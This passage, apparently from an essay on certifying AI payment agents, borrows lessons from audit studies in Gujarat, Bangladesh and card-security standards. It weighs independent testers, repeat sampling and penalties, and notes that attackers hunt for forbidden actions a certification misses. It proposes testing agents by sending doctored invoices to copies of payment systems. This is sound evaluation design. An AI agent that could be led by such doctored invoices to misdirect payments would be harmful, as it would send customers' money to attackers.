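| Feature | Evidence | Equivalent for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors don't depend on the firm they check | Part of the Gujarat package | A group of buyers assigns the tester and pays a flat fee |
| Someone repeats a random sample of the checks | Part of the Gujarat package | A second tester repeats one test in five |
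| Checkers examine the system itself | Records wrongly credited 13 of 36 factories in Bangladesh | The tester tries the payments system and doesn't rely on the authority map |
| Failure is costly | The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up most | Buyers suspend the agent until it passes |
| The firm can carry out the change | Better-managed factories improved more | A small company gets help with setting up the hold on bank details |

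The evidence is strongest for the first two features because the Gujarat experiment compared them with ordinary audits, although it couldn't separate their effects. The evidence for severe penalties is weaker. In Bangladesh the Alliance could suspend factories in both groups, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that threat. The card standard also threatens to cut off shops, but this does little if a faulty shop passes its scan, and the shop with planted faults still got its certificates.

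An auditor's results are harder to check for AI agents than for factories. In Gujarat, the engineers typically repeated a reading about ten days after the auditor's visit, and the plant still had the same boilers and pipes. An AI agent could have a new model by then. If the second tester got a different result, nobody could tell whether the first tester was careless or the agent had changed. The supplier would have to keep the tested version available, or both testers would have to work on the same day.

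Remaining errors also do more harm when attackers search for them. A regulator can use pollution reports that are wrong 5% of the time, because smoke doesn't shift to the chimney an auditor missed. Suppose a certifier tests an agent for 20 forbidden actions, and each has an independent 5% chance of being possible despite a pass. The chance that at least one is possible is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and an attacker will look for it. Of the three studies, only the one on card security involved a system that criminals attack, and its results were the most discouraging.

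Agents also produce few recorded incidents. A Bangladeshi factory with 1,200 workers had about 13 clinic visits a day, so researchers could look for an effect within months. A comparison of certified and uncertified agents might have to follow thousands of agents for a year. Counting blocked attempts would give larger numbers, but better monitoring would also raise the count.

A study of agents could avoid both problems by giving every company the same test. Researchers could send 500 doctored invoices to a copy of each company's payment system and count the payments that reach the wrong account. They would know how many attempts they had made, so the result would not depend on how well each company keeps its logs.
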